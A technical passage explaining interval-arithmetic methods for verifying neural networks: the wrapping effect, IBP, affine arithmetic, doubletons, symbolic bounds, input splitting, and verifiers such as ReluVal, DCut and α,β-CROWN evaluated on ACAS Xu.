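The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass networks have the same hidden layers, so network size doesn't explain the gap between them. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, and the CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as large as the change the certificate allows, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Accounting for rounding error in double precision doesn't reduce the number of certified inputs on any of the networks, but in half precision the method certifies none.

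Accounting for rounding errors in every operation can reduce certified accuracy much more. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, which propagates bounds through the network and adds a rounding term to each product. Even though this accounting underestimates single-precision rounding, the share of CIFAR-10 images that GPUPoly both certifies and classifies correctly fell from 41.26% to 3.00%. On MNIST it fell only from 97.09% to 96.73%.

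Another approach is to translate the network into C and check it with a software verifier that models floating-point arithmetic. Murray notes that the benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and that such verifiers solve few of its problems.

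## What is the wrapping effect, and how much does it cost a network?

The wrapping effect builds up because each step encloses a tilted or curved set of values in an axis-aligned box, and the next step starts from the whole box, including points the computation can't reach.

### A rotating square

Take the square in which x and y both lie in [−1, 1]. A turn of 45 degrees sends (x, y) to

((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

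Interval arithmetic gives each new coordinate the bound [−√2, √2]. Both bounds are exact, because some corner of the square reaches each end. But the box formed by the two intervals also contains the point (√2, √2), which is outside the rotated square because the square's only point with first coordinate √2 has second coordinate 0.

A second 45-degree turn starts from this box and gives [−2, 2] for each coordinate. The true set is now the original square again, because a quarter turn maps the square onto itself. Each turn multiplies the width of the box by √2, so after eight turns, a full circle, the box is 16 times as wide as it was at the start, while the true set is still the original square.

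Turning in smaller steps makes the wrapping effect worse. Each step through an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees multiplies the width by cos α + sin α, a formula Neumaier (2002) derives in *Taylor forms*.

| Steps in a full turn | Angle of each step | Factor per step | Factor per full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.414 | 16 |
| 12 | 30° | 1.366 | 42 |
| 36 | 10° | 1.158 | 199 |
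| 360 | 1° | 1.017 | 480 |

With n steps, α is 2π/n. For large n the factor per step is close to 1 + 2π/n, and (1 + 2π/n)ⁿ tends to e^(2π), which is about 535.

Researchers disagree about whether wrapping is a case of the dependency problem. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, say that the looseness after one turn does not come from dependency, since each coordinate uses x and y only once. Neumaier calls wrapping a special form of dependence that comes from long chains of nested operations. Both descriptions fit the square. Written as a single formula, the first coordinate after two turns is ((x − y) − (x + y))/2, which uses x twice and equals −y. The loss shows up only when a later step combines the two coordinates.

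### Moore, Lohner and Neumaier

Neher and colleagues credit Moore with first observing the effect, in 1965, in his work on guaranteed bounds for differential equations. His method advances the solution in short time steps and encloses all the possible states in a box after each one. In his classic example, u₁′ = u₂ and u₂′ = −u₁, the state moves in a circle. The starting box is [0, 0.1] × [1, 1.1], and the true set remains a square of that size as it rotates. As the time steps get shorter, the growth of the enclosing box approaches a factor of 535 per revolution, even though shorter steps usually make a numerical method more accurate. At that rate, the box is about 53 wide after one revolution and nearly 29,000 wide after two.

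The wrapping effect occurs even when the starting point is exact. In *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, Rump (1999) starts from the number 1 and repeatedly multiplies it by (1 + i)/√2, which is a turn of 45 degrees in the complex plane. At first the only uncertainty is rounding error, in about the sixteenth digit. Each turn multiplies the uncertainty by √2, so after 100 turns it has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and has reached the first digit.

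If each step multiplies the state by a matrix A, interval arithmetic multiplies the box's radii by |A|, as in an affine layer. Over many steps, the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value sets the growth rate, and it can be much larger for |A| than for A. Neumaier gives the matrix with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1/2, so in the long run the true set grows by a factor of 2 per step. Both rows of |A| sum to 10, so the box grows by a factor of 10 per step.

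One early remedy, the parallelepiped method, stores a matrix and a box separately instead of multiplying them out, so the box turns with the solution. Converting each step's new errors into the turned coordinates requires inverting the matrix. If the solution stretches faster in one direction than in another, the parallelepiped becomes thin, the inverse becomes very large and the method breaks down. Rudolf Lohner's method, from his 1988 thesis at Karlsruhe, encloses the parallelepiped in a rotated rectangle aligned with its longest edge. The matrix is then orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, so its inverse is its transpose.

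Neumaier's paper on the wrapping effect, in the proceedings volume *Validation Numerics* (1993), covers an arithmetic on ellipsoids. Any linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, so a rotation alone does not loosen the bounds. Nedialkov and Jackson's *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods* treats wrapping as a question of the interval method's numerical stability, which lets it use eigenvalues in place of the geometric arguments.

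Taylor models, a later approach, describe the set by polynomials in the starting values plus a small remainder interval, so they can follow curved sets. Neumaier reports a comparison on an asteroid's orbit in which a Taylor model program overestimated about 1,000 times less per revolution than Lohner's program but took about 60 times as long. He also shows that Taylor models alone don't remove wrapping, because the remainder interval is still a box and each step multiplies its widths by |A|.

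### What happens in a chain of layers

Suppose a network consists only of affine layers with matrices W₁ to W_k, and the input box has radius r. IBP then gives the output radius

|W_k| · … · |W₂| · |W₁| · r.

The whole chain is also a single affine map with the matrix W_k…W₁, and the interval rule for one affine map is exact for each output. The smallest possible box therefore has radius

|W_k…W₂W₁| · r.

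Each path from an input to an output passes through one unit per layer and contributes the product of the weights along it. For each input and output, the width of the smallest box depends on the absolute value of the sum of these contributions, while the width of the IBP box depends on the sum of their absolute values. IBP is therefore exact if all the paths between each input and each output have the same sign, for example when no weight is negative. It is loose when positive and negative paths cancel.

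In *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) calculated the wrapping effect for random orthogonal layers, a common choice for a network's initial weights. Each row of such an n × n matrix is a random vector of length 1. The entries have an average absolute value of about √(2/(πn)), so the absolute values in a row add up to about √(2n/π). Every layer multiplies the IBP radius by this factor. The radius of the smallest box grows by the factor only once, however many layers there are, because a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal.

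For n = 100 the factor is about 7.98. If every input has radius 1, the output radii are:

| Layers | IBP | Smallest box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 508 | 8 | 64 |
| 6 | 258,000 | 8 | 32,000 |

The ratio also depends on layer size. With 1,000 units per layer instead of 100, the factor is about 25, and six layers make IBP's bounds about 10 million times too wide.

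These figures are for networks without ReLUs. A ReLU never widens an interval, and it halves one that is centred at zero. Halving would lower IBP's growth in this example from a factor of about 8 per layer to about 4, so the width would still grow exponentially with the number of layers. Trained weights are not random, so the loss in a real network has to be measured.

Krukowski and colleagues did this with convolutional image classifiers of three sizes and a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 100 units, for 8 × 8 images of digits. They mixed pairs of images to get inputs close to the boundary between two classes and put a small box around each input. They then compared IBP with affine arithmetic and doubletons, two tighter methods explained with the remedies below. For reference, they ran 1,000 random points from each box through the network and took the smallest box around the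 outputs.

They plot the results on a logarithmic scale. On normally trained networks, IBP soon gave only the trivial bound [0, 1] on output probabilities, even for fairly small input boxes. The two tighter methods gave nearly identical bounds, far narrower than IBP's. For the medium and large convolutional networks, affine arithmetic came close to the sampled box. Random points rarely reach the true extremes, so the tighter bounds are probably even closer to the true range than they appear in the plots.

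Wrapping is worse when a program runs a network repeatedly, as in a control loop, because every pass adds more layers to the chain. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) uses interval arithmetic to prove that certain bad trajectories of simulated controllers exist. The proof for one 1,000-step trajectory needed at least 163 bits of precision, about three times as many as double precision has.

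### The bounds still shrink in proportion to the box

If the number of layers is fixed, wrapping increases the Lipschitz constant of the interval extension, but it stays finite, so the bound still shrinks in proportion to the width of the input box. For the six orthogonal layers, the constant is about 258,000 instead of 8. An input box of width 0.00001 therefore gets a bound about 2.6 wide, and a box ten times narrower gets a bound about 0.26 wide.

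The square that turns eight times shows what happens when we split the box. Cut [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] into N × N smaller squares and run the eight turns on each. A small square has radius 1/N and its bound has radius 16/N, centred on the small square itself, since a full circle brings its centre back. The ratio is 16 however small the squares are. The outermost squares have their centres at 1 − 1/N, so the join of all the bounds reaches out to

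1 − 1/N + 16/N = 1 + 15/N.

| N | Bound on each coordinate |
|---|---|
| 1 | [−16, 16] |
| 10 | [−2.5, 2.5] |
| 100 | [−1.15, 1.15] |
| 1,000 | [−1.015, 1.015] |

The excess width is 30/N, so the bound converges at first order. Only the small squares near the edge push the bound outside the true range. The others have equally loose bounds, but those bounds lie inside the true range over the whole square.

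When the number of steps isn't fixed, no single constant covers every case, but a long computation can still have a useful bound if the starting box is small enough. Neumaier cites Eijgenraam's proof that, in exact arithmetic and under natural conditions, one can enclose the solutions of a differential equation over any chosen time span by making the starting set narrow enough for that span.

The constant matters because, with d inputs, making up for a doubled constant by splitting takes 2^d times as many boxes. Neumaier also warns that when wrapping is strong, the second-order convergence of methods like the mean value form may appear only on very narrow boxes. Most work on network verification therefore also tries to reduce the constant, either by computing the bounds differently or by changing the network.

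### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic stores each quantity as a centre plus a sum of error terms,

c + γ₁ε₁ + γ₂ε₂ + …,

where every εᵢ is an unknown number in [−1, 1]. Different quantities can share the same εᵢ, which records how they depend on each other. Adding or subtracting two quantities means adding or subtracting their coefficients, so a quantity minus itself is exactly 0. Only at the end does the program turn the expression into an interval, whose radius is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

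For the rotating square, x = ε₁ and y = ε₂. After one turn the coordinates are (ε₁ − ε₂)/√2 and (ε₁ + ε₂)/√2. After two they are −ε₂ and ε₁, each with the exact range [−1, 1]. Apart from rounding, the bounds stay exact for any number of turns, and for any chain of affine layers, because affine arithmetic applies all the matrices to the coefficients before taking absolute values. It describes sets called *zonotopes*, which are polygons or higher-dimensional solids that are symmetric about their centre.

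A ReLU needs an approximation if its input can be either positive or negative. For an input v in [−1, 1], the value of max(0, v) always lies between v/2 and v/2 + 1/2, so we can write it as

v/2 + 1/4 + ε′/4,

with a new error term ε′. This has the range [−1/2, 1], which is wider than IBP's [0, 1], but it keeps the link to v that IBP throws away. Krukowski and colleagues use a flatter line, which on this interval has slope 1/4. The range is then [−1/4, 1], at the price of a larger new error term.

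The small ReLU network from the first section adds the outputs of two units that receive x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1. On the unit square its range is [0, 1], and IBP gives [0, 2]. With slope 1/2, affine arithmetic gives

1/2 + ε₁/2 + ε₃/4 + ε₄/4,

where ε₁ comes from x₁ and the last two terms from the ReLUs. The bound is [−1/2, 3/2], which is no narrower than IBP's, although the overlap of the two is [0, 3/2]. If x₁ is in [0.85, 0.95] and x₂ in [0.35, 0.45], both units are active on the whole box and the ReLUs need no approximation. Affine arithmetic then gives the exact range, [0.7, 0.9], while IBP gives [0.6, 1].

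Products can also make affine arithmetic give looser bounds than plain intervals. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, give the example of squaring 2 + ε, whose range is [1, 3]. The standard rule for products gives 4 + 4ε + ε′, with the range [−1, 9], while interval arithmetic gives [1, 9]. The affine range contains zero, so a program that then divides by the result fails. To prevent this, they store an ordinary interval alongside each affine expression and use the overlap, so the result is never worse than with intervals alone.

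IBP stores two numbers per unit. The memory that affine arithmetic needs depends on the input, because every ReLU whose input can have either sign adds an error term. For an image of 784 pixels, affine arithmetic may store 1,785 numbers for each later unit after 1,000 such ReLUs.

### Doubletons and symbolic bounds

Doubletons, which come from the same work on differential equations as Lohner's method, keep the number of terms fixed. A doubleton is a set of the form

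x + C r + Q q,

where x is a centre, C and Q are matrices, r ranges over a box that describes the original input, and q ranges over a box that collects all the errors so far. An affine layer W replaces C with WC and Q with WQ, which loses nothing.

After a ReLU, the method encloses the old and new errors together in a single box, using a coordinate system chosen to keep that box small. One such coordinate system comes from the matrix factorisation that Lohner used. Wrapping still affects the accumulated errors, but not the original input uncertainty. Krukowski and colleagues stress that the program must multiply the matrices together before applying them to the error box. Applying them one at a time would take absolute values at every step, as IBP does.

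The matrix products take time proportional to the cube of the widest layer. Even for the small convolutional network, doubletons took unacceptably long on colour images. Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic instead, which gives similar bounds and is orders of magnitude faster on large networks.

Symbolic bounds keep two linear functions of the inputs for each unit, one that is never above the unit's value and one that is never below it. Because the two can have different slopes, they can follow a ReLU more closely than a single line with an error term. For v in [−1, 1], we have 0 ≤ max(0, v) ≤ (v + 1)/2. In the small network, the upper bounds of the two units add up to

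(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂ − 1 + 1)/2 = x₁ + 1/2,

which is at most 3/2. The lower bound is 0, so the output bound is [0, 3/2], the same as the overlap of IBP and affine arithmetic. The two uses of x₂ cancel because the method adds the expressions before it inserts the range of x₂.

### Networks whose interval bounds are nearly exact

Changing the network can also make IBP's bounds tight. The steep network ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1) from the section on jumps gets an IBP bound 99 wide on a box of width 0.1 centred at zero. The network

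1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1000x))

computes the same function. On the same box, the inner ReLU gives [0, 50], subtracting it from 1 gives [−49, 1], the outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], and the output bound is [0, 1]. This is the exact range. The second network uses x only once, so no large outputs have to cancel.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose lower and upper IBP bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. The classical approximation theorem for neural networks is the special case in which each box is a single point, so it doesn't guarantee tight bounds on wider boxes.

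Their construction has three parts:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, and write f as its minimum plus the sum of the slices.
2. For each slice, build a network that returns 1 where f is clearly above the slice and 0 where f is clearly below it. Clip its output with 1 − ReLU(1 − z), as in the step example, so that IBP can never give it a bound outside [0, 1].
3. Build each of these networks from "bumps" on a fine grid. A bump equals 1 on one block of the grid and falls to 0 before the next grid points.

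Suppose f is clearly above a slice throughout a box. The construction includes a bump that equals 1 on all of that box, so IBP bounds this bump by [1, 1]. The other bumps can only add to the sum, and clipping reduces the result to exactly 1. If f is clearly below the slice, every bump is 0 on the box. IBP can therefore be imprecise only on slices close to the minimum or maximum of f on the box. There are at most two of these at each end, so the error at each end is at most 2 · δ/2 = δ.

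*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most activation functions in use, including the sigmoid, tanh and softplus. The activation function must rise from one limit on the left to another on the right, or be usable to build a function that does. Multiplying a sigmoid's input by a large number turns the sigmoid into nearly a step, and differences of steps can serve as the bumps.

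These theorems limit the error on every box to a fixed δ, but they don't give a rate of convergence. On a box where f varies by much less than δ, the bound may be many times wider than the range of f. The theorems also require f to be continuous. If f has a jump, any continuous network must be wrong by at least about half the jump's height somewhere near it.

The networks can be enormous. With ten grid cells along each side, each input has 55 possible intervals, so d inputs give 55^d blocks. For ten inputs, that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ possible bumps per slice.

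Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues show that no construction can entirely avoid this kind of difficulty. They consider the problem of finding a network's range to within a tolerance δ, when its inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. If δ is more than 1/2, the problem is trivial, because [1/2, 1/2] is always close enough. If δ is less than 1/2, it is harder than any NP-complete problem, provided that coNP is not contained in NP. This standard but unproved assumption is roughly that some logical formulas with no solution also have no short proof that they have none.

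Estimating a network's range is hard because networks can evaluate logical formulas. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a step function applied to x + y − 1.5 returns 1 only when both are 1, which is "and". A step applied to x + y − 0.5 gives "or", and 1 − x gives "not". A network built from these parts has a maximum near 1 if some input satisfies the formula and near 0 if none does, so even a rough estimate of its range is enough to determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

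An efficient method for turning any network into an equivalent one with nearly exact IBP bounds would solve the hard problem, because we could run IBP on the new network and quickly read off the range. So no such method exists, even for networks that are already robust.

### Training for tight bounds

IBP training adjusts a network's weights to give both good predictions and tight bounds, rather than converting a finished network. For each training image, the program computes IBP bounds on the scores for a box around the image. It then computes the loss on the worst scores these bounds allow (the lowest for the correct class and the highest for the others) and adds it to the ordinary training loss. Following the schedule of Gowal and colleagues, Krukowski and colleagues widened the box from zero to its full size over the first half of training and gradually lowered the weight on the ordinary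 loss from 1 to 1/2.

The penalty on wide bounds pushes the network towards smaller weights and towards layers whose paths don't cancel. This limits what the network can compute efficiently, because cancellation is often useful. A network that detects edges, for example, subtracts neighbouring pixels, and its later layers combine many of these differences.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Baader and colleagues cite the best result when they wrote, which Gowal and colleagues (2018) obtained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With each pixel allowed to change by 8/255 of the brightness range, the IBP-trained network classified 49.49% of the unchanged test images correctly, and 32.04% provably kept the correct label under every permitted change. Ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the unchanged images correctly, but without any guarantee. By the approximation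 theorem, for any continuous classifier, however accurate, some network gets nearly exact IBP bounds. Baader and colleagues conclude that when training fails to find such a network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

Krukowski and colleagues saw the same trade-off in 2024. Training with wider boxes brought IBP's bounds closer to those of affine arithmetic but made it harder to reach satisfactory accuracy. Applying affine arithmetic to an already trained network avoids this trade-off because it leaves the weights, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, though it takes more computation than IBP for each input box.

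## How does input splitting turn shrinking bounds into proofs?

To prove that a network's output never exceeds a limit, a verifier needs an upper bound that is no higher than the limit. The computed interval can be several times wider than the true output range and still meet this condition. If the upper bound is above the limit, the verifier can split the input box into smaller boxes, where the bounds are narrower, and prove the property on each of them.

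### The algorithm

Suppose we want to prove that f(x) ≤ t for every x in a box X. We start with a list that contains only X and repeat these steps:

1. Take the oldest box off the list and compute an interval bound for f on it.
2. If the upper end of the bound is at most t, the property holds on this box, so discard the box.
3. Otherwise, evaluate f at the box's midpoint. If f exceeds t there, stop and report the midpoint as a counterexample.
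4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and add both halves to the end of the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds on all of X, because the discarded boxes together cover it.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes an aircraft's steering angle from the distance x to an intruder and the intruder's angle of approach y, where x is in [4, 6] and y is in [1, 5]. Two ReLU units receive 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first unit minus the second. We want to prove that the output is at most 20.

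1. On the whole box, the units have the bounds [11, 27] and [5, 11], so the output bound is [0, 22]. This is too wide to prove the property.
2. At the midpoint (5, 3) the output is 19 − 8 = 11, which doesn't violate the property.
3. We cut the box at y = 3. The output bound is [2, 16] on the lower half and [6, 20] on the upper half, so the property holds on both.

The join of the two bounds is [2, 20]. Both units are active on the whole box, so the network computes x + 2y, and the true range is [6, 16]. Symbolic bounds, which keep each unit's value as an expression in x and y, give [6, 16] without splitting the box.

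### Why the algorithm ends

Let M be the largest true output on X. The margin m is t − M, which is 20 − 16 = 4 in the example. Suppose the interval extension has constant L, so that w(F(B)) ≤ L · w(B) for every box B inside X. If B has width at most m/L, then F(B) has width at most m. F(B) also contains a true output, which is at most M, so its upper end is at most M + m = t, and step 2 discards B.

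The algorithm therefore never cuts a box of width m/L or less. If it always halves the longest side, every box reaches this width after finitely many cuts, so the list eventually empties. In the example, L is 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 and m/L is about 0.57. Three halvings of y and two of x bring both sides down to 0.5, so the algorithm needs at most 32 boxes. It needed only two, because the proof allows for a bound that lies entirely above the largest true output.

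If the property is false, M exceeds t by some v > 0. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of f itself. Every point in a box of width w is within w/2 of the midpoint in each input, so once the box that contains the worst input is narrower than 2v/K, its midpoint also violates the property and step 3 reports it. Taking the oldest box first matters because an algorithm that took the newest first could keep cutting a box whose largest output is exactly t and never reach the violation elsewhere.

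Without a Lipschitz condition, a positive margin may not be enough for splitting to prove a property. The a · b program from an earlier section always returns 1, so the property that its output is at least 0 has margin 1. But its bound stays at [−1, 1] on any box that contains zero and a negative number, so splitting never proves the property.

Rounding also requires some margin. The proof works only if m is larger than r, the width that outward rounding adds to every bound.

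### When the margin is zero

If the largest output is exactly t, no box is narrow enough for the argument above. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives the example of a network that returns x + ReLU(y − x), the larger of x and y. We want to prove that the output is at most 1 when both inputs are in [0, 1].

In the corner box, both inputs lie in [1 − h, 1]. The ReLU receives [−h, h] and returns [0, h], so IBP gives the output bound [1 − h, 1 + h]. Its upper end is above 1 for every positive h. Symbolic bounds with a slanted line above the ReLU reduce the upper end to 1 + h/2, which is still above 1. Halving the box always leaves a smaller corner box with the same problem.

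Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe interval arithmetic with bisection as *complete*, meaning that it finds a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. This is true if the margin isn't zero, but not for the example above.

A tolerance removes the exception. We choose a small δ > 0 and discard a box in step 2 if the upper end of its bound is at most t + δ. Now take any box of width at most δ/L, whose bound has width at most δ. There are two cases:

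- If the upper end is at most t + δ, we discard the box.
- If the upper end is above t + δ, the lower end is above t. Every point of the box then violates the original property, so step 3 reports the midpoint.

The algorithm therefore always ends with either a proof that f(x) ≤ t + δ everywhere or a counterexample to f(x) ≤ t. If the largest output lies between t and t + δ, either answer is possible, and both are correct. For the network that returns the larger input, IBP with a tolerance of δ = 0.01 can discard the corner box once h is 1/128.

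ReluVal, the verifier by Wang and colleagues, can instead stop cutting at a minimum size and leave the remaining boxes unresolved. In one test, they fixed every input of an aircraft network except the distance to the intruder, which ranged from 400 to 10,000, and checked whether the network always advised a strong right turn. ReluVal cut this range into about 262,000 pieces. It proved the property on 163,915 of them, found violations in 98,229 and left one unresolved. The advice changes at a distance of about 6,402, where two scores tie, so the unresolved piece presumably contains the tie. In two further tests with 32,768 pieces each, ReluVal left two pieces unresolved where the advice changed twice and one where it changed once.

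Unresolved boxes matter less if we only want to know how likely a violation is. Boetius and colleagues split the input box and use the pieces to bound the probability that a random input violates the property. The total probability of the boxes where the property certainly fails is a lower bound, and adding the probability of the unresolved boxes gives an upper bound. Further splitting usually narrows the gap between the two, because the boxes around a decision boundary take up less of the volume. In a case study on aircraft networks, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program, SpaceScanner.

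### Which side to cut

The steering example needed only one cut because we cut y at 3. If we cut x at 5 instead, the output bounds are [1, 20] and [2, 21], and the second half remains unproved. Cutting y tightens the bounds more because the output changes twice as fast with y as with x, and the interval for y is also twice as wide.

ReluVal scores each input by multiplying the largest possible size of the output's gradient with respect to that input by the width of the input's interval. Here the scores are 1 · 2 = 2 for x and 2 · 4 = 8 for y, so it cuts y. To bound the gradient, ReluVal works backwards from the output with interval arithmetic. A ReLU unit has slope 1 if it is active on the whole box and slope 0 if it is inactive on the whole box. If its input can have either sign, the slope lies in [0, 1].

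The simplest alternative is to cut the longest side. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on networks inside control loops, notes that this takes little computation but ignores how the network depends on each input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for the verifier α,β-CROWN, covers both rules and notes that the choice of side can vastly change how much the bound improves.

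However, our proof that the algorithm ends relies on cutting the longest side. With IBP, a rule based on gradients can run forever even if the margin is positive. For example, suppose two ReLU units receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁, both inputs lie in [0, 1], and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output equals x₂, so it is at most 1, and we want to prove that it is at most 1.5. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − 1 = 0, so the rule always cuts x₂. But even with x₂ fixed at 1, IBP gives [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2], and the upper bound of 2 is too high. Symbolic bounds avoid this problem because the two uses of x₁ cancel. Another fix is to cut the longest side every few steps, which makes every box shrink and restores the guarantee.

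### Inputs that need no cutting

If the gradient with respect to an input keeps the same sign on the whole box, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases. The largest and smallest outputs then occur at the ends of the input's interval, so ReluVal replaces the interval with its two endpoints and never has to split it.

In the steering example, the output rises with both inputs, so running the network at two points gives the exact range. The largest output is 27 − 11 = 16, at (6, 5), and the smallest is 11 − 5 = 6, at (4, 1).

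The same idea works for the example with zero margin. For x + ReLU(y − x), the gradient bound is [0, 1] for both inputs, so the output never falls as either input rises. The largest output is therefore 1, at (1, 1), which proves the property without any cut. Wang and colleagues state their rule for gradients that are always positive or always negative, which excludes [0, 1], but the argument also works if the gradient can be zero.

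### What ReluVal achieved in 2018

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs (the distance to the intruder aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for possible instructions, such as a weak left turn, and the system picks the instruction with the lowest score.

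The ReluVal paper reports that ReluVal was about 200 times faster on average over 15 properties than Reluplex, an earlier verifier that searches for violations with a specialised constraint solver. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower. ReluVal settled it for all 45 networks in about 4 hours, while Reluplex had not finished after more than 5 days.

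The speed-up ranged from almost nothing on one property to 24,580 times on another. Across all 15 properties, ReluVal took about 178,000 seconds in total and Reluplex took at least 1.5 million, which is at least 8.5 times as long. One property, on which the two were about equally fast, accounts for two thirds of ReluVal's total.

Splitting also found violations that testing missed. ReluVal found a violation in all 40 cases known to have one. An attack that follows the network's gradient from random starting points succeeded in 6 of them with 10 starting points and in 24 with 50.

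Wang and colleagues also measured how much each technique helped, compared with plain interval arithmetic and splitting:

| Technique | Reduction in average number of cuts per box | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic bounds | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choosing the side by gradient and width | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Replacing inputs by their endpoints | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Making modestly fewer cuts can save a lot of time because each level of cutting doubles the number of boxes. If every box needs 26 successive cuts, there are about 67 million boxes. With 13 cuts there are 8,192, or about 0.01% as many.

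Different processors can work on different boxes at the same time, since no box depends on another. Some parts of the input need far more cuts than others, so ReluVal moves work from busy processors to idle ones while it runs.

Wang and colleagues' splitting formula contains a mistake. It divides each of the d inputs into N equal intervals but takes the join over only N boxes, pairing the first interval of every input, then the second, and so on, instead of over all N^d boxes in the grid. For x₁ − x₂ on the unit square with N = 2, the formula covers only the two boxes on the diagonal and gives [−1/2, 1/2], while the true range is [−1, 1]. The mistake doesn't affect ReluVal's proofs, because repeated bisection covers the whole input box. The paper's error estimate, 2L · w(X)/N, is correct for the full grid.

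### Why symbolic bounds become exact away from kinks

A ReLU has a kink where its input is zero. If no unit's input changes sign on a box, every ReLU acts as either zero or the identity, and the network is a single affine function on that box.

Symbolic bound propagation computes this function exactly. The inputs to the first layer are affine in x, so their symbolic bounds are exact, and the verifier can determine which units are active. The first layer's outputs are therefore also affine in x, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The final expression contains each input once, so its interval bound is the exact range.

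The verifier never has to cut such a box again. If the upper end of the bound is at most t, the property holds on the box. Otherwise, the upper end is the true output at some corner of the box, and that corner is a counterexample. IBP may still have to cut the box, because its bounds can be loose even for an affine network, as in the steering example.

Boxes that contain a kink still have loose bounds. Suppose a unit's input ranges over [−h, h], and we want a straight line that is never below the ReLU on this interval. The line must be at least 0 at −h and at least h at h, so it is at least h/2 at zero, where the ReLU returns 0. The error is therefore at least h/2 whatever slope we choose. This is why the corner box in the zero-margin example has the upper bound 1 + h/2. Halving the box only halves the excess, so convergence is still first-order.

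Most splitting happens in boxes that contain a kink and have a small margin. If the margin is large, the bounds may be tight enough to prove the property despite the kinks, and a box without kinks needs only one symbolic bound to decide it.

### Cuts that follow the kinks

A kink usually lies along a slanted line or surface, which cuts parallel to the axes can't follow. In the zero-margin example, the kink is the line y = x. If we cut the square along this line, the ReLU is active on one side, where the output is x + (y − x) = y, and inactive on the other, where the output is x. Both are at most 1, so this one cut proves the property.

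Hjort and Rezine built a verifier called DCut that makes such cuts. It picks a ReLU unit whose input can have either sign and takes the two linear expressions that bound this input from below and above. It then divides the box into up to three pieces:

- where the lower expression is at least 0, the unit is active
- where the upper expression is at most 0, the unit is inactive
- where the lower expression is at most 0 and the upper one at least 0, the unit can still be either

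For a unit in the first layer, the two expressions are the same, so two pieces are enough.

The pieces are no longer boxes, but the bounding method needs a box. DCut therefore switches to rotated coordinates, one of which measures the distance from the cut. It finds the range of each new coordinate on the piece with linear programming, which computes the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. In the example, the new coordinates are (y − x)/√2 and (x + y)/√2. On the piece where y ≥ x, they range over [0, √2/2] and [0, √2], respectively.

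This alone doesn't prove the property, because the upper bound on the output is still 3/2. The rectangle in the new coordinates is larger than the triangle it encloses, which is the wrapping effect again. So DCut reruns the analysis in the original coordinates, treating the unit as active. The output expression becomes y, which is at most 1.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut analysed fewer pieces in 93.53% of cases. In one case it needed 64 pieces where ReluVal needed 33,000, and in another 17,532 where ReluVal needed 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because it solves linear programs for its cuts. It still finished in under 10 seconds in 90.62% of cases, and the slowest took 146 seconds. Hjort and Rezine note that DCut isn't guaranteed to finish on every property, and that whether it finishes depends on the symbolic bounds and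 on which units it picks for the cuts.

### Current verifiers

Leading verifiers combine splitting with symbolic bounds or zonotopes, and most can run on graphics processors to bound many boxes at once. α,β-CROWN can split either the input box or the ReLU units. PyRAT splits the input for small networks and the ReLU units for large ones, and CORA splits both at once. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes splitting the input alone impractical for images.

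The most recent comparison is in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). It includes 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186, proving the property for 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. Two of these properties took ReluVal 2.6 and 4.3 hours in 2018, although hardware has also improved since then.

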